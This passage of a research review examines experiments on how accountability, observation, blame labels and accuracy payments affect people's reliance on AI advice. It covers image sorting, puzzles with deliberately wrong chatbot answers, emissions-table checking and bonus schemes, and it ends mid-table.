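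People who opened more detailed pages did choose better applicants, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. As with the pilots, this may only mean that careful people both check more and choose better. Even if checking was the cause, the correlation for the first job implies that seven extra pages would add only about a quarter of a correct choice. With around 30 people per group, the experiment could easily miss an improvement of half a correct choice, so it can't show that the extra checking was useless.

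Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the notice failed because accountability helps when people answer for their reasoning, not for the result. This explanation fits poorly, since the notice told participants that they would have to explain their reasoning. The notice may instead have failed because it did not make them feel much more responsible. Participants who received it agreed more strongly than the other groups that they had checked the ratings because data protection law made them feel responsible, but only their instructions had mentioned the law.

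The difference between the two instructions may be that only the warning gave people a reason to expect mistakes. Both told participants to check the ratings, but someone who assumes that a system works may see a legal duty to check it as a formality. This is consistent with a flight simulation that Kupfer and colleagues describe, in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who only got prompts to verify it. In other experiments, people who had seen an aid fail during training relied on it less afterwards. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that employers could put deliberate errors into a system and point out the ones that staff miss.

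### When an observer can see how often people follow the AI

AI systems can record each time a person accepts a recommendation, and employers can use these records to hold staff accountable. David Almog ran two experiments in 2025 on what happens when people know someone will look at their record.

In both, people sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as dog, knife or truck. After each choice they saw an AI system's recommendation and, if it differed, could switch to it or keep their own answer. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, so always taking its answer would have scored about 85%.

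Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, recruited 220 people online and paid each a $5 bonus if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct. Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won. Half also knew that the researcher on the call would compare their use of the AI with the average. This comparison did not affect their pay.

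In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), Almog hired 450 freelance workers on Upwork, an online job platform, for what they took to be an ordinary job. It paid $10, and workers whom a personnel specialist rated highly had a chance of a second job at $20. The specialist saw how accurate each worker's final answers were and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to rate people only on how accurate they would be in the same task with the same AI help.

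| | Online participants, use not reviewed | Online participants, use reviewed | Freelancers, use hidden | Freelancers, use visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which people switched to the AI's answer | 44.0% | 39.5% | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers that were correct | 80.9% | 78.2% | 79.1% | 76.4% |

In both experiments, being observed made people follow the AI less and lowered their accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. The freelancers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers when their use of the AI was visible, but these answers were no better. Almog found no sign that they became more selective about when to switch answers.

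A short calculation indicates that people in the online experiment who expected a review were hardly more selective in relying on the AI, since they gave up good advice almost as readily as bad. The AI was right in 85 of 100 rounds and people's first answers in about 47. This gap of 38 must come entirely from the 55 or so rounds in which the two disagreed, so switching to the AI's answer in one of those rounds gained an average of 0.69 correct answers (38 ÷ 55). People who expected a review switched 4.5 fewer times per 100 rounds. If they had given up those switches at random, they would have lost 3.1 correct answers. They actually lost 2.7, which is about the same given the uncertainty in these figures.

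Almog explains this with a simple model. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever their confidence in their own answer is below κ, the chance that the AI is right. If the worker expects an evaluator to mark them down by the equivalent of λ correct answers for each switch, they should switch only when their confidence is below κ − λ.

A later part of the study, in which rehired workers rated each other, provides an estimate of λ. Their pay depended partly on the future accuracy of the person they were matched with, and higher ratings made a match more likely. They still penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, which makes λ about a third. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the threshold falls to about 52%, so a worker who is 60% sure of an answer should keep it even though the AI is more likely to be right.

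So the workers were right to expect a penalty, at least from people like themselves. But they seem to have overreacted. For each switch they gave up, they lost about 0.63 correct answers (2.7 ÷ 4.3), nearly twice the penalty they avoided.

Some of the freelancers also heard that the specialist knew about their good track record. They reduced their use of the AI just as the others did, so they were probably not worried only about seeming incompetent to a stranger. When Almog let workers choose a trait to emphasise in their public feedback, those whose feedback would also mention their AI use were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgment. However, Almog had reminded them that heavy AI use might concern future employers, which may have influenced the choice.

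In the online experiment, the whole effect seemed to come from participants who were not white, but Almog did not base this comparison on a specific prediction. Among the freelancers, the effect was similar across demographic groups, so the earlier difference may have been due to chance.

These results resemble conformity more than self-criticism. The audience had asked for accuracy, but people acted on their guess that the audience would disapprove of relying on AI. The effect might reverse in an organisation whose managers are known to favour AI. In Almog's model, people who expect a reward for switching follow the AI too often, which also lowers their accuracy.

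A colleague can have a similar effect to an evaluator. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people wrote computer programs with a human partner and an AI assistant, and the partner could see what they asked the AI. Participants said this made them more careful to understand the AI's code before using it, and less of their final code came from the AI. One did not want a partner to look down on them for relying on AI. Careful reading was thus mixed with concern for appearances, and using less AI code doesn't show that people caught more of its mistakes. In one pair that hardly talked, 56% of the code still came from the AI.

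### Letting the AI take the blame

If accountability makes people check more, reducing it should make them check less. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) tested a similar idea with 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. Each manager reviewed five documents that contained errors. The documents were identical, but the researchers told some managers that an AI tool had produced them, and others that an "AI employee" or a human employee had.

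The labels had no significant effect on the managers as a whole. But 23% of them worked for organisations that already listed AI systems on their organisational charts. With the "AI employee" label rather than the "AI tool" label, these managers assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI. They caught 7 points fewer of the errors, a fall of 16%, which implies that they caught about 44% with the "AI tool" label. They also asked for an additional review 22 points more often.

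These managers seem to have left the checking to someone else. If every reviewer in an organisation did this, several layers of review could still miss most errors. However, the subgroup had only about 290 managers, split among three labels, and effects that appear only in a subgroup often fail to replicate. The experiment also can't show that the shift in accountability caused the weaker checking, since the label may have caused both separately.

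### What people expect to be criticised for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. The experiments suggest that it also matters what people are accountable for:

| What people were told | Effect on checking | Effect on errors or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| They must answer for their overall performance or accuracy (simulated cockpit, 2000) | More checking | Fewer errors of both kinds |
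| They are accountable (professional pilots) | Not reported separately | No significant effect |
| The law makes them responsible, and they must explain their reasoning (personnel selection) | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| An observer will see how often they follow the AI (image sorting) | No sign of better checking | Less reliance and lower accuracy |

A plausible explanation is that people protect themselves against the criticism they expect. In the cockpit task, participants could expect criticism for missing an event or pressing the wrong button, which they could best avoid by looking at the gauges. Participants in Almog's experiments expected criticism for agreeing with the AI too often, and their best protection was to agree less. The legal notice may have been too general to suggest any particular failure.

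But the tasks also differed, which could explain some of the contrast. Checking a gauge takes a second and shows whether the aid is right. Opening dozens of pages about job applicants takes much longer, and someone sorting blurred images can only look at the same image again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort. Holding people accountable for accuracy might therefore achieve little when checking is slow or impossible, and observers might do less harm when people can quickly find out whether the AI is right.

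To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary what people answer for within a single task. The registered trial *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* comes close to doing this. Its first experiment, with about 400 participants, compares people who are responsible for an AI tool's errors with people who know that a separate team is responsible for them. A second experiment of the same size will distinguish between bearing the blame, having one's performance monitored, and being able to challenge the AI's output. The researchers plan to measure the weight of advice and the accuracy of the forecasts, which should show whether monitoring again makes people give up good advice.

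## Paying people to be right when a chatbot offers the answer

The workers in Almog's experiments followed the AI less because someone might think badly of them for it. Paying for correct answers avoids this problem because the payment is the same whether the worker or the machine found the answer. Earlier experiments with human advisors left it unclear whether such payments change how people use advice. Three experiments with AI advice, from 2025 and 2026, had different results. In one, people with money at stake followed bad advice less often. In another, they also became better at telling good advice from bad. In the third, the money made no difference.

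### Film questions that the chatbot got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five studies with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make up an answer. Participants could always say they didn't know.

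In the first study, people without a chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult one declined 6%. The chatbot failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so in the second study, anyone who asked for advice saw one of three answers that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, had given earlier. This time, people without a chatbot declined 44% of the questions, and people who could ask for advice declined 3%.

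Better models would have given better advice. In July 2026 the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They were often right, although all three got the question about Monica's car (a blue Toyota Aygo) wrong. The experiments therefore show how people respond to bad advice, but provide little evidence of how often chatbots give it.

The other three studies added money. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know". In Study 3, with 843 people, the screen reminded them of this rule at every question. The last column of the table adds up the gains and losses over six questions:

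| Study 3 | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Average result in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot, no money | 27.8% | 40.5% | 31.7% | |
| No chatbot, money | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% | −3 cents |
| Chatbot, no money | 10.5% | 87.8% | 1.7% | |
| Chatbot, money | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% | −36 cents |

Without a chatbot, the money led people to hold back wrong answers, and they gave about as many right ones as before. With a chatbot, people asked for advice less often when money was at stake (4.53 times in six questions, down from 5.27) and gave more right answers. But they still said "I don't know" to only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% among people who had no chatbot. They would have done better by saying it to every question, which would have lost them nothing.

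Without money at stake, people who could consult the chatbot gave fewer than half as many right answers as people who couldn't, so some of them must have given up correct answers they would have reached alone.

The penalty failed to make participants with a chatbot more cautious because it gave them a reason to act on their doubts, but they had few. Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 2, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. Those with both a chatbot and money at stake averaged 73.5, compared with 37.7 for those with money at stake but no chatbot. If the chatbot group thought of these ratings as probabilities, they expected to gain about 4.7 cents per answer, so answering was a sensible choice. In fact they got only 17% of the questions right and lost about 6.4 cents on each.

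Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the chatbot would weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" answers, but they found no clear sign of this. In Study 3, the money raised the share of such answers by nine percentage points without the chatbot and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Study 2, which explained the payment only once, at the start, the money had no significant effect on these answers in either group. Study 3's reminders about the payment may explain why the results differed, although Study 3 also dropped the confidence ratings, which could have encouraged people to guess.

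### Better judgment or general distrust

In Study 4, advice appeared next to every question whether people wanted it or not. People who saw it got 7% of the questions right without money at stake and 14% with it, while people without advice got 27% right either way. Copying every suggestion would have produced a score close to that 7%, roughly 6% to 11%, because the researchers' answer key accepted one or two of the 18 recorded answers, such as that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green.

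So the money made people ask for less advice and reject more of the bad advice they saw. This doesn't show that their judgment improved, because greater suspicion of the chatbot would have produced the same result.

Researchers can tell whether paying people helps them recognise bad advice, or only makes them reject more advice, only if some of the advice is right. Suppose that money makes people reject 20 more of every 100 suggestions. If every suggestion is wrong, all 20 rejections are justified, even if people chose them at random. If only half of the suggestions are wrong, people who choose at random will reject about ten good suggestions and ten bad ones, while people who can recognise an error will reject mostly bad ones.

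Experiments that give people only wrong advice can therefore be misleading. If the AI in Almog's experiments had always been wrong, people's reluctance to follow it would have made them more accurate, and Almog might have concluded that being watched improves judgment.

The drop in requests for advice suggests general distrust, because people decided whether to ask before seeing the answer. An implausible answer to an earlier question may have made them suspicious, but they would still have been judging the chatbot as a whole. Some participants may also have looked up answers elsewhere, which the researchers didn't record. But if money had led many people to do this, it should also have raised accuracy among those without a chatbot, and in Studies 3 and 4 it didn't.

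### Puzzles with right and wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions, assigned randomly, made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. In the first of the three experiments, which offered no bonus, people who consulted the chatbot followed about 80% of its wrong answers.

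The third experiment had 450 participants. In one group, each correct answer earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery, and people learned immediately after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other group got neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone also solved one puzzle, at a random point in the sequence, without the chatbot. The first two rows below cover only the puzzles on which people consulted it:

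| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People given the bonus and feedback followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. This is evidence of selective reliance, because simply trusting the chatbot more or less would have raised or lowered both. Without the bonus and feedback, people followed right advice only about 8 percentage points more often than wrong advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart. With them, the difference was about 35 points.

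People also seem to have had good reasons for rejecting the chatbot's answers. When people in the group with the bonus and feedback consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 58% of the time, gave the correct answer instead 37% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer only about 5% of the time. The puzzles weren't multiple choice, so someone who rejected the advice blindly would rarely have guessed the correct number.

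They probably did this by solving the puzzles rather than by becoming better judges of chatbots. The bonus and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points on the puzzle without the chatbot, more than on the others. Anyone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 shillings can tell that a chatbot's answer of 10 is wrong. This is a good way to check advice, but it works only for questions that people can answer themselves.

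### Why wrong advice still did so much harm

Even with the bonus and feedback, people were correct 81.0% of the time when the chatbot was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave treat this gap of about 35 points as a sign of cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. The gap was only slightly larger, at about 38 points, without the bonus and feedback.

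However, the size of the gap is a poor measure of surrender. Suppose people can solve 64% of the puzzles alone, as this group could, and always trust their own answers on those. On the other 36%, they know they are stuck, so they follow the chatbot, which has an even chance of being right. They would be correct on every puzzle when the chatbot is right and on 64% when it is wrong. Their gap would be 36 points even though they used the advice perfectly.

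A better way to measure the harm is to compare people's accuracy with the chatbot to their accuracy without it. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell by 19 percentage points among people with the bonus and feedback, and by 12 points in the other group. By this measure, the bonus and feedback did not reduce the harm from wrong advice. They made people much better at solving the puzzles, but wrong advice took away part of that improvement.

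Correct advice raised accuracy by 26 points for people without the bonus and feedback, but by only 17 points for people with them. Averaged over correct and incorrect advice, people with the bonus and feedback were right 63.3% of the time with the chatbot and 64.2% without it, so a chatbot that was right about half the time did not help them overall. These comparisons are rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

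People may have kept accepting wrong answers partly because Shaw and Nave chose ones that people tend to think of first. When a chatbot gives such an answer, it confirms what the person already believes. Participants were just as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

Feedback is also limited as a warning because it comes too late to correct the answer just given. Someone who learns that the chatbot got one puzzle wrong has a reason to check its answer to the next, but the feedback doesn't show whether that answer is wrong.

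People who rarely used the chatbot gained the most. Among those who consulted it once or never, the share of correct answers rose from 45% to 65%. Among those who consulted it more than once, the share rose from 27% to 41% when the chatbot was wrong. But Shaw and Nave found no clear difference between the two groups in how they responded to the bonus and feedback. People also chose how much to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

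### The bonus or the feedback

The same people received both the bonus and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which of the two made them more accurate. Either could have done so alone. The bonus may have led people to put more effort into each puzzle. The feedback may have taught them that the chatbot makes mistakes, which the other group never learned for certain. It may also have taught them that the puzzles are tricky, leading them to look harder at the next one after an obvious answer turned out to be wrong.

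Some evidence suggests that the feedback caused much of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's experiment. In the Nairobi experiment, making the bonus a hundred times larger raised the share of correct answers to trick questions by 10 percentage points. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, 20 cents, a lottery entry and feedback together raised it by 22 percentage points when there was no chatbot. It would be surprising if the 20 cents had caused most of that increase. The participants and questions differed, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

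The forecasting tournament had a similar problem. To separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback, researchers would need four groups, given the bonus, feedback, both or neither. An employer would want to know the answer. Paying for accuracy is expensive but possible wherever someone eventually checks the work. Immediate feedback is easy to give in an experiment but unavailable for most real decisions, because nobody yet knows the right answer.

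### Checking emissions figures

Marcoccia and colleagues used quiz questions, as did Shaw and Nave. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025, since published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*) tested the effect of payment on a real office task with 2,784 people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment on the effort of correcting an AI. Participants looked at ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. For each table, they saw a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as the emissions for 2020, and had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and included mistakes that AI systems really make.

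The researchers varied three things at random. Half of the participants were told that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75 on top of their £1.95. Half had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The first three figures were all right for some participants and all wrong for others. For everyone, four of the remaining seven were wrong, and the researchers measured accuracy on those seven.

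The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on how many errors people caught. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small or have seemed out of reach, and that participants may already have been doing their best. All three are plausible. If one person in ten wins £0.75, the bonus averages 7.5 pence per participant, about 4% of the fixed payment. Many participants also seem to have taken the task seriously, since they spent longer on each table than the researchers expected.

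More money could not have helped people who didn't know what to look for. Participants caught 82% of the errors with a wrong digit and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand an on-screen definition to spot. Only 21% correctly judged the AI's figure for one table from BlackBerry. The figure was right, but recognising this required knowledge of two methods of counting emissions from electricity.

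Having to type the correct figure made people mark fewer figures as wrong, both when the figures were wrong and when they were right. This small amount of extra work therefore made people rely on the AI's advice more, whereas the bonus had no effect. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the typing requirement (68%, compared with 66% without it), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group of people look for errors and another correct them, so that nobody can save work by overlooking a mistake.

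Seeing three wrong figures at the start did not change how people treated the other seven. Nobody told them the figures were wrong, so those who missed the errors had no reason to become more careful. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, by contrast, the people with the bonus learned about such mistakes straight away.

The strongest predictor of accuracy was what people thought of AI in general. About 1,200 of the participants had filled in a questionnaire a week earlier. The sceptics among them caught more errors and also rejected more correct figures, but they were more accurate overall, partly because most of the figures that counted were wrong. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the sceptics would have had few errors to catch and many more correct figures to reject, and they might well have done worse than people who liked AI.

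### A bonus worth an hour's pay

If the payment in the emissions experiment was too small, a larger one should work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind offered a larger one. They hired people by the hour to check whether sentences written by an AI system were accurate. Some of these people had help from a second AI system, which searched the web for evidence. The study used sentences that the second system had been unsure about, and its own verdicts on them were right only about 60% of the time.

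Some participants could double their pay. If they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% of their ratings right, they received a bonus equal to their hourly rate. These are the shares of correct ratings:

| Help from the AI assistant | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 72.4% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. A third version of the assistant also showed its reasoning and verdict, and the bonus did not improve accuracy there either. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw it still did significantly worse than people who worked alone, even though both groups could earn the bonus. So the prospect of double pay did not stop people from relying too much on the assistant, but leaving out its reasoning and verdict did, with or without a bonus.

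The bonus may have helped people who worked alone. On the hardest sentences, which were the ones the assistant got wrong, they were right 67% of the time with the bonus and 61% without it. The difference was only just significant (p = .049). If the effect is real, the bonus helped people judge these sentences on their own but did not help them resist the assistant's wrong answers.

One weakness is that the groups with both the assistant and a bonus took part a week later than the others. Another is that the payment rule didn't reward every correct rating. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of reaching the 80% threshold with six ratings but only a 19% chance with 25, so they would do best to stop early. People who were already well above 80%, or saw no hope of reaching it, had little reason to try harder. People with a bonus took longer over each sentence, which could mean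 that they were more careful or that they had noticed the advantage of rating fewer sentences.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Money for accuracy | Feedback on each answer | How people could check the advice | Effect of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | No | By remembering the film | Less bad advice followed |
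| Shaw and Nave | 20 cents and a lottery entry per correct answer | Yes | By solving the puzzle | More right and less wrong advice followed (together with feedback) |
| Beck and colleagues | £0.75 for the top 10% | No | By reading the table and applying the definitions | None |
| Jain and colleagues | An hour's pay for 80% accuracy | No | By searching for evidence | No gain in overall accuracy |

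The size of the payment explains little by itself, since the largest payment had no clear effect on accuracy. How the payment depends on the answers may matter more. Every answer counted toward a person's earnings in the first two experiments, but most answers did not in the other two.

Whether people could detect an error seems at least as important. Most people can solve a trick puzzle if they stop to think, so extra effort quickly helps. Someone who has misunderstood a definition or found a misleading web page can work much harder and still not notice the mistake. The film questions are harder to explain this way, because effort can't give someone a memory of Monica's car. On those questions, the money seems mainly to have made people less willing to accept the chatbot's answer.

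Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes: Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had people look for fake reviews with an AI's help and raised the pressure by making them feel that they might lose money. With more at stake, participants rejected wrong advice more often and used the AI's advice more appropriately overall. Potential losses may have a stronger effect than potential gains. Marcoccia and colleagues also used potential losses, while Shaw and Nave's participants could only gain.

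Paying people for performance can also make them rely more on an algorithm. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues had almost 1,500 people estimate prices with or without algorithmic advice. People relied on the advice more when their pay depended on their own performance, or on how they did in a contest, than when they received a fixed amount. Greiner and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of what Arkes and Ashton found in the 1980s and 1990s. It agrees with the Dutch experiment in which paid students stayed slightly closer to a formula.

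This result seems to conflict with the film experiment, where money made people use a chatbot less. Both results would make sense if people with money at stake try harder to judge sources, and so use good ones more and bad ones less. But relying more on an algorithm helps only if the algorithm is more accurate than the person, and an average increase in reliance doesn't show whether people relied more on its better estimates.

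Researchers have rarely tested any of this directly. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by online workers, published up to 2023. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, usually without explaining how the researchers set the amount, and only 12 discussed how the incentives might have affected the results. The few that deliberately varied the payment had mixed results. One found that rewards affected overreliance, and another that the amount at stake did not affect people's trust in the AI.

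A trial at Clemson University, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), was due to finish collecting data in October 2026. Participants count objects in pictures with and without an AI's recommendation, and the researchers study the effect of fines for wrong answers. Participants can check the recommendation by counting again. If the effect of fines depends on whether people can detect errors, the fines should work better here than on the emissions tables.

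Another weakness of a bonus for accuracy is that people can earn most of it by copying when the AI is usually right. If each correct answer earns 20 cents and the chatbot gets nine out of ten right, someone who copies all ten earns $1.80, and someone who checks every one can earn at most 20 cents more. Few people would check ten answers for 20 cents, which is one reason to pay for independent work instead, as *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) did.

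## Paying a bonus for working without the AI's answer

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer, Satzger and Sun used a simple model to work out when people are better off copying the AI's answer, and designed a bonus for working without it. They tested two versions of the bonus on 180 people. Both made people accept the AI's answer much less often, but neither clearly made them more accurate.

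### When it pays to accept the AI's answer

Suppose a person can either accept the AI's answer or work the case out alone. A correct answer earns a reward g, a wrong one costs a penalty b, and working alone costs effort c. If the AI is right with probability p and the person with probability q, the two options are worth:

accepting = p × g − (1 − p) × b = p × (g + b) − b

working alone = q × g − (1 − q) × b − c = q × (g + b) − b − c

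The b at the end of both lines cancels out. Dividing by g + b then shows that accepting is at least as good whenever

p ≥ q − c ÷ (g + b)

The last term accounts for effort. It is how far the AI's accuracy can fall below the person's before working alone becomes worthwhile.

If g + b is 6 units and c is 1, the allowance is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17 percentage points. Someone who is right 80% of the time when working alone will then accept any answer with at least a 63% chance of being right. If the AI's answer has a 70% chance of being right, working alone adds 10 points, which are worth 0.6 units, less than the 1 unit of effort required. If g + b rises to 60 units and the effort stays the same, the allowance falls to 1.7 points. The same 10 points are now worth 6 units, so the person should work alone.

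The model comes from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), which used it to train AI systems to work with people. In one example, a person never makes a mistake when solving the task alone, but the effort costs half of what a correct answer earns. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, even this person should accept any AI answer that is at least 75% likely to be right.

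This is a sensible choice for someone who values the saved effort more than the lost accuracy, though Holstein and colleagues call it overreliance. It becomes a problem when the employer has more at stake than the employee. If an error matters ten times as much to a ministry as to the official who makes it, the official may accept answers at 63% when the ministry would want 78%.

### Bigger decisions are often harder to check

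Higher stakes reduce the allowance only if the effort of checking grows more slowly than the stakes:

| Stakes (g + b) | Effort (c) | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 17 points |
| 60 | 1 | 1.7 points |
| 60 | 10 | 17 points |
| 60 | 20 | 33 points |

The effort may well grow just as fast in high office. An official can check next month's arrivals at one reception centre with a few phone calls, but checking a national forecast may mean rebuilding it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), another theoretical model, makes a similar assumption: early checks catch the obvious errors, while deeper ones require recalculation, other sources or outside experts. In one of its example formulas, the second half of a complete check takes 40% more effort than the first.

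The stakes in the rule are also those the person feels, which can be much smaller than the stakes for others. A bad refugee forecast may leave thousands of people without shelter while the official faces only an awkward meeting.

Experiments with mazes support the idea that both effort and reward matter. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had 731 people choose among four exits with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. People who saw only its answer accepted wrong answers more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the AI's route was drawn on the maze, because a wrong route visibly ran through a wall.

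In one of the five studies, 114 people solved large mazes, with a low bonus for one half and a high bonus for the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was high, but drawing the route for them reduced this error by more than twice as much. Making an answer easier to check may therefore prevent more errors than raising the bonus, at least for small sums and simple puzzles.

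Higher stakes also strengthen the case for deferring to an AI that is more accurate than the person. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, accepting the AI's answer is better by 1.6 units when the stakes are 6, and by 7 units when they are 60.

### What the model leaves out

The model allows only two choices, which correspond to a weight of advice of 1 or 0, so it cannot represent a compromise between two estimates.

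People can also use the AI's answer and check it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) adds this third option to a computer simulation in which people learn from experience how good the AI is. They overestimate it when they don't check its answers. If they also tend to copy colleagues who accept answers unchecked, checking declines across the whole group. An official's choice may therefore depend on what is normal in the office as well as on personal effort and reward.

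The model's most important omission is probably that people misjudge their own accuracy and the AI's. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time but believes they are right 90% of the time, and the AI's answer has an 80% chance of being right. With 6 units at stake, this person accepts any answer with more than a 73% chance of being right, so they make the right choice by accident. With 60 units at stake, the threshold rises to 88%, and they reject the AI's better answer. Higher stakes can therefore make overconfident people's decisions worse, even if they follow the model exactly.

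*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment in which this kind of overconfidence was common. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They responded to the AI's estimates almost as strongly as they should have, but relied far too much on what they found out themselves.

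People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a 100% probability that it was true than when it gave a 50% probability, which fits the model well.

### How large the bonus should be

To cancel the allowance for effort, Holstein and colleagues add a bonus for people who work alone and get the answer right. Since a person earns it with probability q, it is worth q × bonus on average. This equals the cost of the effort when

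bonus = c ÷ q

Someone who is right 80% of the time and whose effort costs 1 unit needs a bonus of 1.25 units. Someone who is right half the time needs 2 units, because they earn the bonus less often. With the right bonus, people accept the AI's answer exactly when it is at least as likely to be right as their own.

If the bonus is too large, people work alone even when the AI is more likely to be right. For a person who is right 80% of the time, a bonus of 2 units for each correct answer reached without the AI is worth 1.6 units on average, 0.6 more than is needed to make up for the effort. With 6 units at stake, that person will reject the AI's answer unless it is at least 90% likely to be right. With 60 units at stake, the same excess raises the threshold only to 81%.

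Even the correct bonus can lead people to waste effort. It makes them work alone when they are 80% likely to be right and the AI is 79% likely to be, although the extra percentage point is worth only 0.06 units to someone with 6 units at stake. An employer with ten times as much at stake gains 0.6 units, which is still too little to justify the effort. The bonus makes most sense when the employer loses so much from a mistake that the effort hardly matters in comparison.

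An employer also has to know c and q, which differ between people and between cases. Effort can be measured. In another study, Vasconcelos and colleagues let people choose between mazes that gave more help but paid less and mazes that gave less help but paid more. People gave up about 2 cents more per maze for a drawn route than for written directions. Few employers could run such a test for every kind of decision.

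### Two bonuses for sorting images

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on a task like the one in Almog's experiments, sorting distorted images into 16 categories. Each participant had five minutes for 30 images. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, then chose to accept the answer or classify the image themselves, in which case the AI's answer disappeared before they picked a category. The AI was better than people on ten of the images, worse on ten, and about equal on the other ten.

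Each group had 60 people who could earn up to £1.80, on top of a fixed £1. One group got no bonus for solving images, one got a fixed bonus for each image they solved correctly, and one got a larger bonus only on the half of the images where the AI's confidence was below 50%:

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it oneself | None | 3p | 6p if AI confidence was low |
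| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Acceptance fell sharply with both bonuses, though probably by less than in these figures. Holstein and colleagues weighted the averages towards people who behaved more consistently, so someone who never accepted an answer counted much more than someone who accepted half of them. Their separate figures for the three kinds of image average about 21% for the fixed bonus and 33% for the targeted one.

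The changes in accuracy are too small to distinguish from chance. Holstein and colleagues report a t value of 5.04 for the one-point gain with the targeted bonus, but the gain is only 0.09 standard deviations. A gain that small would produce a t value of 5.04 only with about 6,700 people per group, so the test seems to have counted the weights as extra people. With 60 people per group, the t value is about 0.5. The drop in acceptance is still significant when calculated with 60 people per group, with t values above 7.

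The targeted bonus looks better on the images where it should have helped most:

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
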